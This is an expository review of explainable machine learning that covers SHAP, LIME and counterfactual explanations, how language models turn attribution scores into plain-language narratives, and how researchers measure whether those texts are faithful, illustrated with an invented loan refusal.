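# Explaining opaque machine-learning models in plain language: methods, readers and evaluation

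## What is explained, to whom, and what makes an explanation good?

Banks and hospitals use machine-learning models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a patient has a disease. Such a model learns from past cases how to predict an outcome from facts about a new case, called features. Often nobody can tell from the prediction why the model made it. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to supply the reasons, and part of its work is putting them into ordinary sentences for a doctor, a loan officer or a rejected applicant.

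Such sentences explain the model's prediction, not the outcome in the world. Suppose we explain that a model rated a borrower as risky because the loan is long. This explanation is correct if loan length raised the model's estimate of the risk, whether or not long loans cause people to default. A model finds correlations in its data, and these may not be causal.

### Opaque models and explanations after the fact

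Some models need little explaining, at least to a trained reader. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so the coefficients show what each feature does. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) contrasts linear models with tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, and with deep neural networks. Both kinds of model perform so many operations that no one can learn a feature's role by inspecting the parameters. Their flexibility lets them capture more patterns, but it also makes them opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that a person cannot read the reasons for a prediction from the model's structure.

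Opacity is partly a matter of degree. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish three levels of transparency. A person can work through a simulatable model in their head from start to finish. With a decomposable model, a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation separately. With an algorithmically transparent model, a person can analyse mathematically how it gets from input to output. A system with thousands of simple rules is not simulatable, even though each rule is easy to read. The audience matters too, since people without statistical training may need further explanation even of logistic regression, a standard example of a transparent model.

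One response to opacity is to build a transparent model instead. The other is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, present arguments for and against post-hoc methods. These methods leave the model's performance untouched, and they suit industries such as banking, where quality checks already take place after a model is built. Critics object that the explanations can be false, and doubt that a model can be explained at all if it wasn't designed to be. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists several researchers who advise against these methods in high-stakes settings. However, transparent design does not guarantee correct explanations either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully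 Interpretable NLP Systems*, point to attention, a component of language models that many researchers treated as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. In their view, the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, while a global one describes how the model behaves across cases. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a 2026 paper on weather and climate models, gives the examples of a farmer deciding when to plant, who may need an account of one forecast, and a government body setting water policy, which may need a view of the whole model. Local and global explanations can differ because a feature that matters a great deal on average may hardly matter in a given case. Doctors and loan applicants usually ask about one case, so most texts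 written for them are based on local explanations.

### Three ways to explain one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the opaque model with a simple one that holds only near a single case (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). LIME makes many altered copies of the case by switching parts of it off, runs the opaque model on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a linear model with a few features to the results, and its coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

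A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible and holds everything else constant. Wachter and colleagues add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because some things about a person cannot change, and that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than one. Counterfactual explanations don't require examining the model's internal workings or knowing what causes what in the world.

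Most research on explanatory texts relies on SHAP. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, call it the dominant approach for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan applications). Like LIME, SHAP produces a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its influence on one prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They based it on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing joint earnings among the people who produced them.

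Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, take every possible group of the others, work out how much the profit rises when that employee joins the group, and form a weighted average of the rises. With features in place of employees and the prediction in place of profit, the formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

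*D* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of them without feature *i*. Vertical bars denote the number of features in a set. *v*(*S*) is the model's average prediction when only the features in *S* are known, so the term in square brackets is the change in that average when feature *i* is also known. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The sum is therefore the average effect of feature *i* on the prediction over all orders in which the features could be revealed.

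Take a model with two features, A and B. When neither is known, the prediction is the baseline of 0.30. With A alone it is 0.45, with B alone 0.40, and with both 0.60. There are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. If A comes first it raises the prediction from 0.30 to 0.45, and if it comes second it raises it from 0.40 to 0.60:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.45-0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60-0.40) = 0.175$$

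$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40-0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60-0.45) = 0.125$$

The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the baseline and the prediction. On their own, A accounts for 0.15 of it and B for 0.10. The remaining 0.05 appears only when the two occur together, and the averaging splits it equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee set three conditions for an attribution. The first is this exact fit, and the second is that a feature missing from the input scores zero. The third is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its score must not fall. They proved that, among methods that add up feature scores in this way, only the Shapley value meets all three. LIME's usual settings can break the first or the third.

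Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so software that applies the formula fills the gap with values from elsewhere, often other cases in the data, and averages the resulting predictions. There are several ways to fill the gap, and the choice affects the scores. The number of groups of features also doubles with every added feature, reaching 131,072 with 17 features, so programs either estimate the scores from a sample of groups or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

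A SHAP value is relative to a reference. For a linear model with independent features, it equals the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, even if the model weights income heavily.

### An invented loan refusal

The following case is invented. A lender's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default. The average estimate is 0.30, and the lender refuses a loan when the estimate is above 0.50. One applicant asks for a loan over 48 months. The model puts the risk at 0.60, and the lender refuses. SHAP divides the difference from the average as follows:

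| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | | | 0.30 |
| Loan length | 48 months | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| Account balance | 150 euros | +0.12 | 0.62 |
| Credit history | five years, clean | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Repayments | 30% of income | +0.05 | 0.60 |

Each SHAP value is an average over all 24 orders of the four features, so the intermediate sums in the running total are not predictions that the model would make for anyone. The table shows that loan length raised this estimate the most and that the clean credit history lowered it.

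The explanation does not show how the applicant could get the loan. The 0.20 for loan length is the average effect of learning that the loan runs for 48 months, not the effect of switching to 36 or 24 months. Subtracting it would leave 0.40, comfortably below the threshold, but that does not mean that a shorter loan would have been approved. To find the effect of a shorter loan, one has to run the model again with the new length. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a similar mistake, in which someone correctly picks out the most important features from an attribution but then wrongly infers which way to change one of them, which the attribution does not show.

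Van den Bulck and colleagues print part of an explanation that a language model wrote for an applicant in the German Credit dataset, a collection of loan applications from 1970s Germany. The predictive model had put the risk at 70%. The explanation starts with the loan length of 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 months among approved applicants. It then mentions the low account balance and adds that the credit history "actually worked in your favor".

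### The developer, the expert and the person affected

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability as the details and reasons that make a model's functioning clear or easy to understand for a certain audience. Researchers group audiences differently, and some include managers and regulators. For explanations of single predictions, three kinds of reader account for most cases.

The developer builds the model and wants to find its faults. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that sorts online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and gets 94% of the test cases right. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who sees this can tell that the accuracy figure is misleading and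 knows what to remove from the data. In the loan case, the developer might check whether the 0.20 for loan length reflects real risk or a quirk of the lender's records.

A domain expert, such as a doctor or loan officer, knows the subject but usually not how the model works, and has to decide how far to rely on a particular prediction. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, a 2022 paper on the ambiguity of the word, holds that such readers want explanations at the level of their own field and may not need insight into the technical workings. A loan officer might know that the applicant keeps savings at another bank, in which case the 0.12 for the low balance overstates the risk. Engineers do not always provide the explanation these readers need. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe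 engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a clear rationale. The people who must act on it want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention, and whether the data behind it are sound.

The lay person affected by the decision may know neither the field nor the technology. Wachter and colleagues name three things this person may want to do: understand why the decision was made, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result next time. The law sometimes supports these aims by imposing a duty to explain. In the loan case, the table partly explains the decision, and it helps the applicant contest it because they can check whether the balance really was 150 euros. To learn what to change, the applicant needs a counterfactual. An applicant who receives only the numbers cannot even understand the decision, since,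 as Van den Bulck and colleagues observe, applicants cannot be expected to know what a SHAP value such as +0.135 means.

The same evidence can serve all three readers if it is worded differently for each. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes three texts from one set of SHAP values, on predictions of diabetes and stroke. The clinician's version can keep medical detail, the patient's aims for readable wording that does not alarm, and the data scientist's keeps the ranking and relative size of the SHAP values. The system holds the prediction and the SHAP values fixed, so the versions are meant to differ only in how they present the evidence.

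### Intelligible, plausible, faithful

Intelligibility is how well a particular reader can understand and use an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on one another, while a lay person may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. No reader can take in hundreds of weights at once, even if each one is exact. Madsen and colleagues observe that more abstract forms of explanation, such as sentences, are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less well.

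Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg, drawing on earlier work, argued for keeping the two strictly separate, and much of the later research adopts their terms.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without sounding right to a reader, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues recount a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A faithful explanation of a model trained on those data would list the number among its reasons. A doctor would rightly find this absurd, and the explanation is valuable because its absurdity exposes the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the reverse case, in which a program learns to write explanations by imitating the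 reasons people give. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model works. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation, and suggest that this combination may be the worst of all.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In another thought experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking explanations, distrust the odd ones, and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell by reading whether an explanation fits the model would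 already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and so leaves out some detail.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness slightly differently, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Behaviour is easier to observe than reasoning, but formal tests based on it can still give conflicting results about which of two explanations is more faithful.

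### From model to explainer to text

An explanation in words is usually produced in two steps. An explainer such as SHAP or LIME first turns the model's behaviour into scores, and a template or a language model then turns the scores into sentences. The second step uses only the scores, not the model itself, so "faithful" can mean two things. An explanation is faithful to the explainer if its text agrees with the explainer's output, and faithful to the model if it agrees with how the model reaches its prediction.

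In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) check texts against the SHAP table. They state that the result applies to the model only if we assume the table is fully faithful to it.

In the loan case, each step can fail separately. Suppose the text says that the applicant's credit history counted against them. The table lists credit history at −0.07, so the error arose in the writing, and anyone with the table can catch it. Now suppose the text reports every score correctly, but SHAP has given loan length a score of 0.20 when the model in fact relied mostly on the account balance. The text matches the table but still misinforms the applicant. To find that error, someone has to test the explainer against the model. The applicant can't detect either error because they see only the text.

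A text may also contain statements that neither comparison covers. For example, the statement that long loans are risky because more can go wrong in four years is a claim about the world, and no entry in the table confirms or contradicts it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions and assess them under plausibility. In their football example, a text explains that a team's many fouls lowered its chances of an award and adds that people dislike aggressive play. Such statements come from the writer's general knowledge and are a large part of what makes a text read as an explanation instead of a list of numbers.

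## How are a model's outputs turned into text?

### Filling in a template

The simplest way to turn attribution scores into sentences is a template, a set of fixed sentences with gaps. A program picks the features with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, and puts them in order. It then fills the gaps with each feature's name and value, and writes "raised" or "lowered" depending on the sign of the score. For the invented loan refusal, a template might produce this text:

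> The model estimates a 60% risk of default, compared with an average of 30%. The most important feature is loan length (48 months), which raised the estimate by 20 percentage points. Account balance (150 euros) raised it by 12 points, credit history (five years, clean) lowered it by 7, and repayments (30% of income) raised it by 5.

A program can turn a table of attribution scores into a description, a text that restates the scores in sentences. The program always produces the same description from the same table, and a wrong number can come only from the table or from a bug in the program.

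Some developers still choose templates over language models so that the text cannot contain anything invented. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) uses a template for this reason in a system that explains image classifiers by the shapes that influenced them. The system adds up the Shapley values for each kind of shape, ranks the kinds, turns each into a phrase such as "a small circular structure", and puts the phrases into a fixed sentence. The sentence lists the shapes in order but omits their scores, so a reader of the paper's example cannot tell that the first shape contributed 0.42 and the second only 0.18.

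A template can mislead even when it copies every score correctly. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) print a text from TalkToModel, a template-based dialogue system from 2023, about a loan applicant whom a model rated a good risk. The text describes the amount of credit as a positive influence on the prediction but doesn't state which outcome counts as positive, so the amount seems to have helped the applicant. Elsewhere in the paper, Cedro and Martens interpret the same positive score as a push towards bad risk.

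### Prompting a language model

The other main method is to give the scores to a language model along with instructions for writing. Van den Bulck and colleagues publish a prompt of this kind for people whom a model has classified unfavourably, such as rejected loan applicants. It has five parts:

1. a description of the dataset and of what the model predicts
2. an explanation of SHAP values, including which outcome a positive value favours
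3. the applicant's feature values, with averages or distributions for accepted applicants where available, followed by the predicted probability and the threshold for refusal
4. the three features with the largest SHAP values, and those values
5. the writing task

In the writing task, the language model must explain the probability, the reasons for the decision, how each of the three features contributed, and what the applicant should do next. It must address the applicant directly in at most 250 words, without bullet points, SHAP numbers or any discussion of algorithms.

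Instructions like these lead to a narrative, a text that links the features into a connected account of why the prediction came out as it did. The loan refusal might then read as follows:

> The lender refused your application because its model estimated a 60% risk of default, above the 50% limit. The length of the loan raised the estimate most, since a lot can change in 48 months. The 150 euros in your account raised it further, because that would not cover much if your circumstances changed. Your five years of clean credit history lowered the estimate, but not enough to offset these two problems. Repayments would also take 30% of your income, which added slightly to the risk.

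Both texts cover the same four features in the same order. The narrative also gives the lender's limit, which connects the estimate to the refusal, and sets the credit history against the two main problems. Anyone with the case file can check these additions. The narrative also says that a lot can change in 48 months and links loan length to account balance, but the table supports neither claim. The narrative implies that the low balance matters more because the loan is long, whereas SHAP scored each feature separately and showed no such dependence. The narrative omits the scores, so the applicant cannot tell that loan length counted four times as much as the repayments.

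Narratives can also add advice that goes beyond the scores. Van den Bulck and colleagues print a narrative for an applicant in the German Credit data that ends with advice to choose a loan of closer to 18 months, as the most effective step, and also to borrow less and build up the account balance. The researchers rate this narrative as fully faithful because every value, direction and rank it gives for the top three features is correct. The advice may be sound, but the procedure doesn't rerun the credit model with a shorter loan. The advice is based on the language model's judgment and the comparison with accepted applicants.

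### How readers responded to XAIstories

The prompt extends earlier work by Martens, Hinns and colleagues, *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025). They used GPT-4 to write "XAIstories", with one version for SHAP values and another for counterfactual explanations.

For the SHAP version, the prompt to GPT-4 contained a description of the data, an explanation of how SHAP works, and a table of feature values and SHAP values. GPT-4 had to write a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made the prediction, covering only the most important features in at most eight sentences and ending with a summary. The prompt also included whether the prediction had turned out to be correct, which a lender would not know when deciding on a loan.

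The counterfactual version explained mistakes by an image classifier. A program divided each image into labelled segments, blurred them one at a time, and checked whether the classification changed. In one case, the classifier misclassified a lighthouse as a missile, but no longer did so after the program blurred a cloud. From this result and a written description of the image, GPT-4 generated the possible explanation that the cloud resembled the trail of a missile launch.

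Martens and colleagues ran four surveys. The first three measured what people thought of the stories, and the fourth also measured how well people performed with them.

In the first survey, 82 lay people wrote their own two-line explanations of image errors and then compared them with generated ones. In 75.4% of cases, they found the counterfactual story at least as convincing as their own. The figure was 66.8% for stories that GPT-4 wrote without the counterfactual. Both figures combine "similar" with "more convincing", and Martens and colleagues tested them against 50%. But there were three possible answers, so people choosing at random would have reached about 67%. In a simple average over the six images, about 39% preferred the counterfactual story, 36% rated the two as similar, and 25% preferred their own. Martens and colleagues also report a large gain in speed, since people took 68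 seconds to write an explanation and 5 seconds to judge a generated one. This compares writing with reading, so it shows that the stories save people writing time but doesn't show that they help anyone understand faster.

The second survey asked 66 lay people about SHAP stories on football and school results. They found the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2% of cases. Most also found the stories easy to interpret (92.4%), felt more confident that they understood the prediction (79.7%), thought they had understood it faster (87.5%), and said they would like to use such stories (92.2%). They saw the features and the story but not the SHAP values, so they could judge whether the story was plausible but couldn't check it against those values.

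In the third survey, 36 data scientists from the researchers' own network, who did see the SHAP values, answered the same questions. They found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% felt more confident in their own understanding, and 44.4% thought they understood the prediction faster. However, 91.7% expected the stories to make a general audience more confident, and 88.9% expected them to help that audience understand faster. Five objected that the stories contained assumptions that might be wrong, and six thought the stories added little to the plot.

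In the fourth survey, 68 people acted as bank employees and answered questions about credit decisions. They answered each question once with a SHAP story and once with a SHAP plot, about a different applicant each time.

| Question | With a story | With a plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
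| Which statement corresponds to the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the credit? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The table shows the share of correct answers for the first three questions, and the differences on the first two are statistically significant. The last row shows how often people made the same decision as the model, so a higher figure is not necessarily better. People took 10.6% longer with the stories and preferred them to the plots, by 72% to 85% depending on the aspect.

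This is evidence that the stories improved performance, but the 50-point gain on the first question may not all reflect better understanding. That question asked people to choose a summary, and GPT-4 was instructed to end every story with one. People reading a story could therefore look for the answer that matched its last lines, while those given a plot had to work out a summary themselves. The second question is a better test of understanding, and the gain there was 16 points.

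A convincing tone also does not guarantee that a story is accurate. Martens and colleagues give an example loan story that describes the applicant as living in their own house, although the data list the housing as rented.

### Setting the style by example

Martens and colleagues controlled the style of their stories with instructions. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses examples instead. A user writes a few explanations in the style they want, and a language model imitates them. Zytek explains in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* that people find it easier to write what they want to see than to define it.

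Explingo's Narrator uses GPT-4o to write the text from a short statement of what the model predicts and a list of features with their values and SHAP values. When given no examples, it wrote that the living area of a house raised the price by 16382.07 units. The researchers wanted something closer to "about $16,000".

The Grader gives each text four scores:

- Accuracy is 1 if all the information in the text is correct and 0 otherwise. Leaving out a feature does not count as an error.
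- Completeness is 2 if the text gives every feature with its value and direction, 1 if it includes every feature but lacks some values or directions, and 0 if a feature is missing.
- Fluency runs from 0 to 4 and measures how closely the style matches the user's examples.
- Conciseness also runs from 0 to 4. A simple formula gives full marks up to a set number of words per feature and none from twice that length.

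Zytek and colleagues weight the scores so that each contributes up to 4 points to a total of 16. The Grader can also filter out texts that score too low, in which case users see the usual chart instead. The researchers compared its accuracy and completeness scores with human labels on 50 texts for each measure, and the scores matched 96% of the labels. They had used the same texts to refine the Grader's prompts, so agreement on new texts could be lower.

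For the main test, they took four public datasets, on house prices, student results, poisonous mushrooms and malware in PDF files. From these they made nine smaller datasets, each with hand-written examples in its own style. The averages were as follows, with each score out of 4:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
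| One hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| Five hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| Five hand-written, five generated | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 |

Style improved sharply with the first example, but accuracy and completeness fell. MIT News reports that the language model also became more likely to introduce errors as the team added more written guidelines to control style.

Some of the measured loss of accuracy probably comes from the Grader. One of the PDF datasets scored 0 for accuracy in the settings the paper reports separately. Its examples used expressions such as "larger file size", and the Grader had no averages to check them against. A score of 0 on one of nine datasets lowers the average by 0.44, which would be half of the fall from 4.00 to 3.11.

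The Narrator produced the generated examples in the last row, and the researchers kept only those that the Grader scored highly. Zytek and colleagues report the best total, 15.03, for one hand-written example and three generated ones, with an accuracy of 3.80. But the accuracy scores they list separately for the nine datasets under their two best settings average only 3.21, so the advantage of this mixture is doubtful.

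In a trial, a much smaller language model, Mistral-7B, wrote fluently but inaccurately, scoring 3.91 for fluency and only 0.98 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues did not test any of the texts on readers.

### What later systems changed

Later researchers kept the arrangement of XAIstories and Explingo, in which an explainer supplies the reasons and a language model does the writing. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which presents software for comparing explainers, explicitly limits the language model to putting the scores into words, because the model's own account of a decision might be unfaithful.

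The prompt in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) lists each feature's average beside its value and SHAP value. Van den Bulck and colleagues use averages for accepted applicants only, which they consider more relevant than averages for everyone. The averages give the language model a basis for writing that a loan is unusually long, and a checker can use them to verify the claim. This deals with the problem Explingo had with words such as "larger".

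In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, the language model revises its text after receiving separate feedback on faithfulness and coherence, whereas Explingo's filter only withholds poor texts from the user.

Developers also adapt the instructions to the reader. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that helps analysts find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. It computes 280 SHAP values for each account and passes the ten largest to a language model. The language model may use only these ten features and must name the ones that support each warning sign, so that analysts can trace the warning back to the data. People review the texts periodically. Van den Bulck and colleagues, who write for applicants, pass on three features and tell the language model not to copy the features' database column names, which an applicant may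 not recognise.

### Do narratives explain better than descriptions?

Cedro and Martens argue that explanations should be narratives. In their view, a description lists what influenced a prediction but leaves readers to work out for themselves why it occurred. They draw on research in linguistics and the social sciences, which finds for example that breaks in a text's cohesion slow readers down. From this they derive four rules for a narrative:

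- It has a beginning, middle and end, joined by connecting words.
- It states causes and effects.
- It reads fluently and not like a list.
- It uses a varied vocabulary, with an emphasis on active verbs.

They also propose seven measures of how far a text is a narrative. All seven involve perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each next word of a text and high when it cannot. The first, the Continuous Structure Rate, shows how much perplexity rises when a program shuffles the sentences:

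$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

Each sentence in a narrative should depend on those before it, so shuffling the sentences should disrupt a narrative more than a description. Cedro and Martens compare a narrative and a description of the same credit decision. Shuffling raises the narrative's perplexity by 52%, from 15.10 to 22.89, and the description's by 40%, from 4.65 to 6.49.

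Five other measures are based on how quickly perplexity falls as sentences are added. Cedro and Martens compute perplexity for the first sentence, then for the first two, and so on, and fit the curve *y*(*x*) = *A* · *r*^*x* + *C*, where *x* is the number of sentences. A small *r* means a fast fall. Repetition also makes a text predictable, so they divide *r* by the square of a proportion that should be high in narratives. Each measure uses a different proportion, that of distinct word pairs, connecting words, cause-and-effect expressions, different words or verbs. Lower results count as more narrative. In the credit example, *r* is 0.15 for the narrative and 0.13 for the description. The proportions of distinct word pairs are 0.92 and 0.62, so the narrative scores 0.18 and the description 0.33.

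The seventh measure, the Fluency-Diversity Rate, rewards text that is both varied and predictable:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(\text{share of distinct word pairs})^2}{\ln(\text{PPL})}$$

None of these measures assesses whether the text is true or explains anything. Cedro and Martens wrote a meaningless paragraph, which says for example that the outcome is what it is, to show that such text can easily score well on older measures of text quality. They do not report its scores on their new measures, but their published figures are enough to calculate one. The paragraph has a share of distinct word pairs of 0.94 and a perplexity of 17.37, which gives a Fluency-Diversity Rate of 0.31, the same as the genuine narrative.

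The measures also do not consistently distinguish templates from narratives. Cedro and Martens applied them to texts from seven methods on six datasets. A template with one sentence per feature scored best on three of the seven measures for the credit data. It also scored best on the measure based on connecting words in four of the six datasets.

XAIstories and a version of it with the four rules added ranked highest on average across all the measures. But much of the contrast with other methods comes from single-sentence texts. Most of the measures cannot be calculated for one sentence, and in those cases Cedro and Martens gave the text the lowest rank. Their clearest evidence that the rules help is that adding them significantly improved Explingo on the shuffling measure, but the original Explingo had no score on that measure because one sentence cannot be shuffled. When they compared the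 multi-sentence template with the four methods that prompt a language model for several sentences, they found significant differences on only one measure, the Fluency-Diversity Rate, and for only two of the methods. With six datasets, the test could detect only large differences.

More seriously, some of the sample narratives get the explanation wrong. In the credit case, the applicant's age, rented home and loan duration have negative SHAP values, so all three pushed the prediction in the same direction. The version of Explingo with the narrative rules presents age as lowering the risk but the rented home and loan duration as raising it. It concludes that the factors tipped the prediction towards higher risk, although the model had rated the applicant a good risk. The connecting words, causes and conclusion that the rules require make this false account look well reasoned.

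Experiments with readers are needed to show whether narratives help people more than descriptions do, and Cedro and Martens acknowledge that they did no large-scale human assessment. The XAIstories surveys do not answer the question either, because they compared stories with plots. The gains may have come from the narrative form, from the use of words instead of a chart, or from the selection of a few features.

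In the closest comparison of plain and fluent wording, the plain wording worked better. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, explained three small language models that answer questions about a passage. An explainer identified the sentence that most influenced an answer. They either quoted this sentence in a fixed template or had GPT-4o mini turn the explainer's evidence into one fluent sentence. A judge model then predicted how the explained model would answer another question about the same passage. The template raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the fluent version raised it by about 2. However, the fluent version was a short restatement rather than a full narrative, and the reader was a language model rather than a person.

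## How is the text checked against the attribution scores?

A program can easily check a description made from a template, because each number has a fixed place. A language model words every text differently, so the loan length may appear anywhere and its importance may be phrased in many ways. Researchers therefore have a second language model turn the text back into a table, which a program can compare with the explainer's scores. This comparison measures only whether the text is faithful to the explainer.

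### Turning the text back into a table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues developed this method for texts based on SHAP values, and several later studies adopted it. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes the text from a table of the most important features, four in their experiments. Its instructions require it to make clear how important each feature was and in which direction it pushed the prediction.
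2. A second language model, the extractor, receives the text, a description of the dataset, and the names and meanings of all the features. It does not receive the SHAP values.
3. For each feature in the text, the extractor records the rank in order of importance, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction) and the value, if the text gives an exact number. For a word such as "many" it records no value. It also sums up in one sentence any general assumption that the text offers as a reason.
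4. A program compares the recorded ranks, signs and values with the original table.

The extractor works without the attribution scores because it could otherwise copy the right answer from the table wherever the text was vague or wrong.

The measures adapt earlier ones from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which compare the most important features in two explanations. Here the text takes the place of one of the explanations. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use the same formula for rank accuracy, sign accuracy and value accuracy:

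$$\text{XA} = \frac{\sum_{x_j \neq \phi} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)}{n - \sum_{x_j = \phi} 1}$$

X stands for rank, sign or value, and *n* is the number of features in the text. *x*<sub>j</sub> is what the extractor recorded for feature *j*, and *x*<sub>j</sub>\* is the correct entry. *δ* equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. *ϕ* means the extractor found nothing to record. The formula therefore divides the number of correct entries by the number of entries the text supplied.

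### Scoring a faulty text

Suppose a language model writes this about the invented loan refusal:

> The model estimated a 60% risk of default. The most important reason was the 48-month length of the loan, which raised the estimate. Your credit history came second and your account balance of 510 euros came third, and both raised the estimate further. Your monthly repayments raised it slightly.

The extractor's record and the original table compare as follows:

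| Feature | Rank (text / table) | Sign (text / table) | Value (text / table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 1 / 1 | + / + | 48 months / 48 months |
| Credit history | 2 / 3 | + / − | none / five years, clean |
| Account balance | 3 / 2 | + / + | 510 euros / 150 euros |
| Repayments | 4 / 4 | + / + | none / 30% of income |

Two of the four ranks are correct, so rank accuracy is 0.50. Three of the four signs are correct, so sign accuracy is 0.75.

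The rank score is harsh, because swapping two neighbouring features counts as two errors. It also ignores how badly the order is wrong. If a text put the least important of four features first and kept the others in order, all four ranks would be wrong and the score would be 0, the same as for a complete reversal. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention a possible refinement, Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of features are in the right order. Of the six pairs, swapping two neighbours puts one in the wrong order, moving the last feature to the front puts three in the wrong order, and a complete reversal puts all six in the wrong order.

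### Three ways to treat an omitted value

The faulty text gives two values, one right and one wrong, and omits the other two. Its value accuracy depends on how a study treats the omissions:

| Treatment of omitted values | Calculation | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Leave them out | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Count them as misses | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues exclude omitted values from the calculation, as the formula above shows. They let the language model choose which values to mention, because a text that included every number would be harder to read. Van den Bulck and colleagues also treat omitted values as missing rather than wrong.

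*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens) counts omissions as correct. Its formula awards a point whenever the extractor records no value, and always divides by the total number of features.

The strictest rule comes from older measures for comparing two explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines these with a fixed number of top features as the denominator, so a feature missing from one explanation lowers the score. Musicco and colleagues appear to treat omitted values the same way. Their system deliberately leaves measurements out of its texts for patients, and those texts get a value score of 0.000. However, that score could also come from a special rule for texts without any values, where the formula above would divide by zero.

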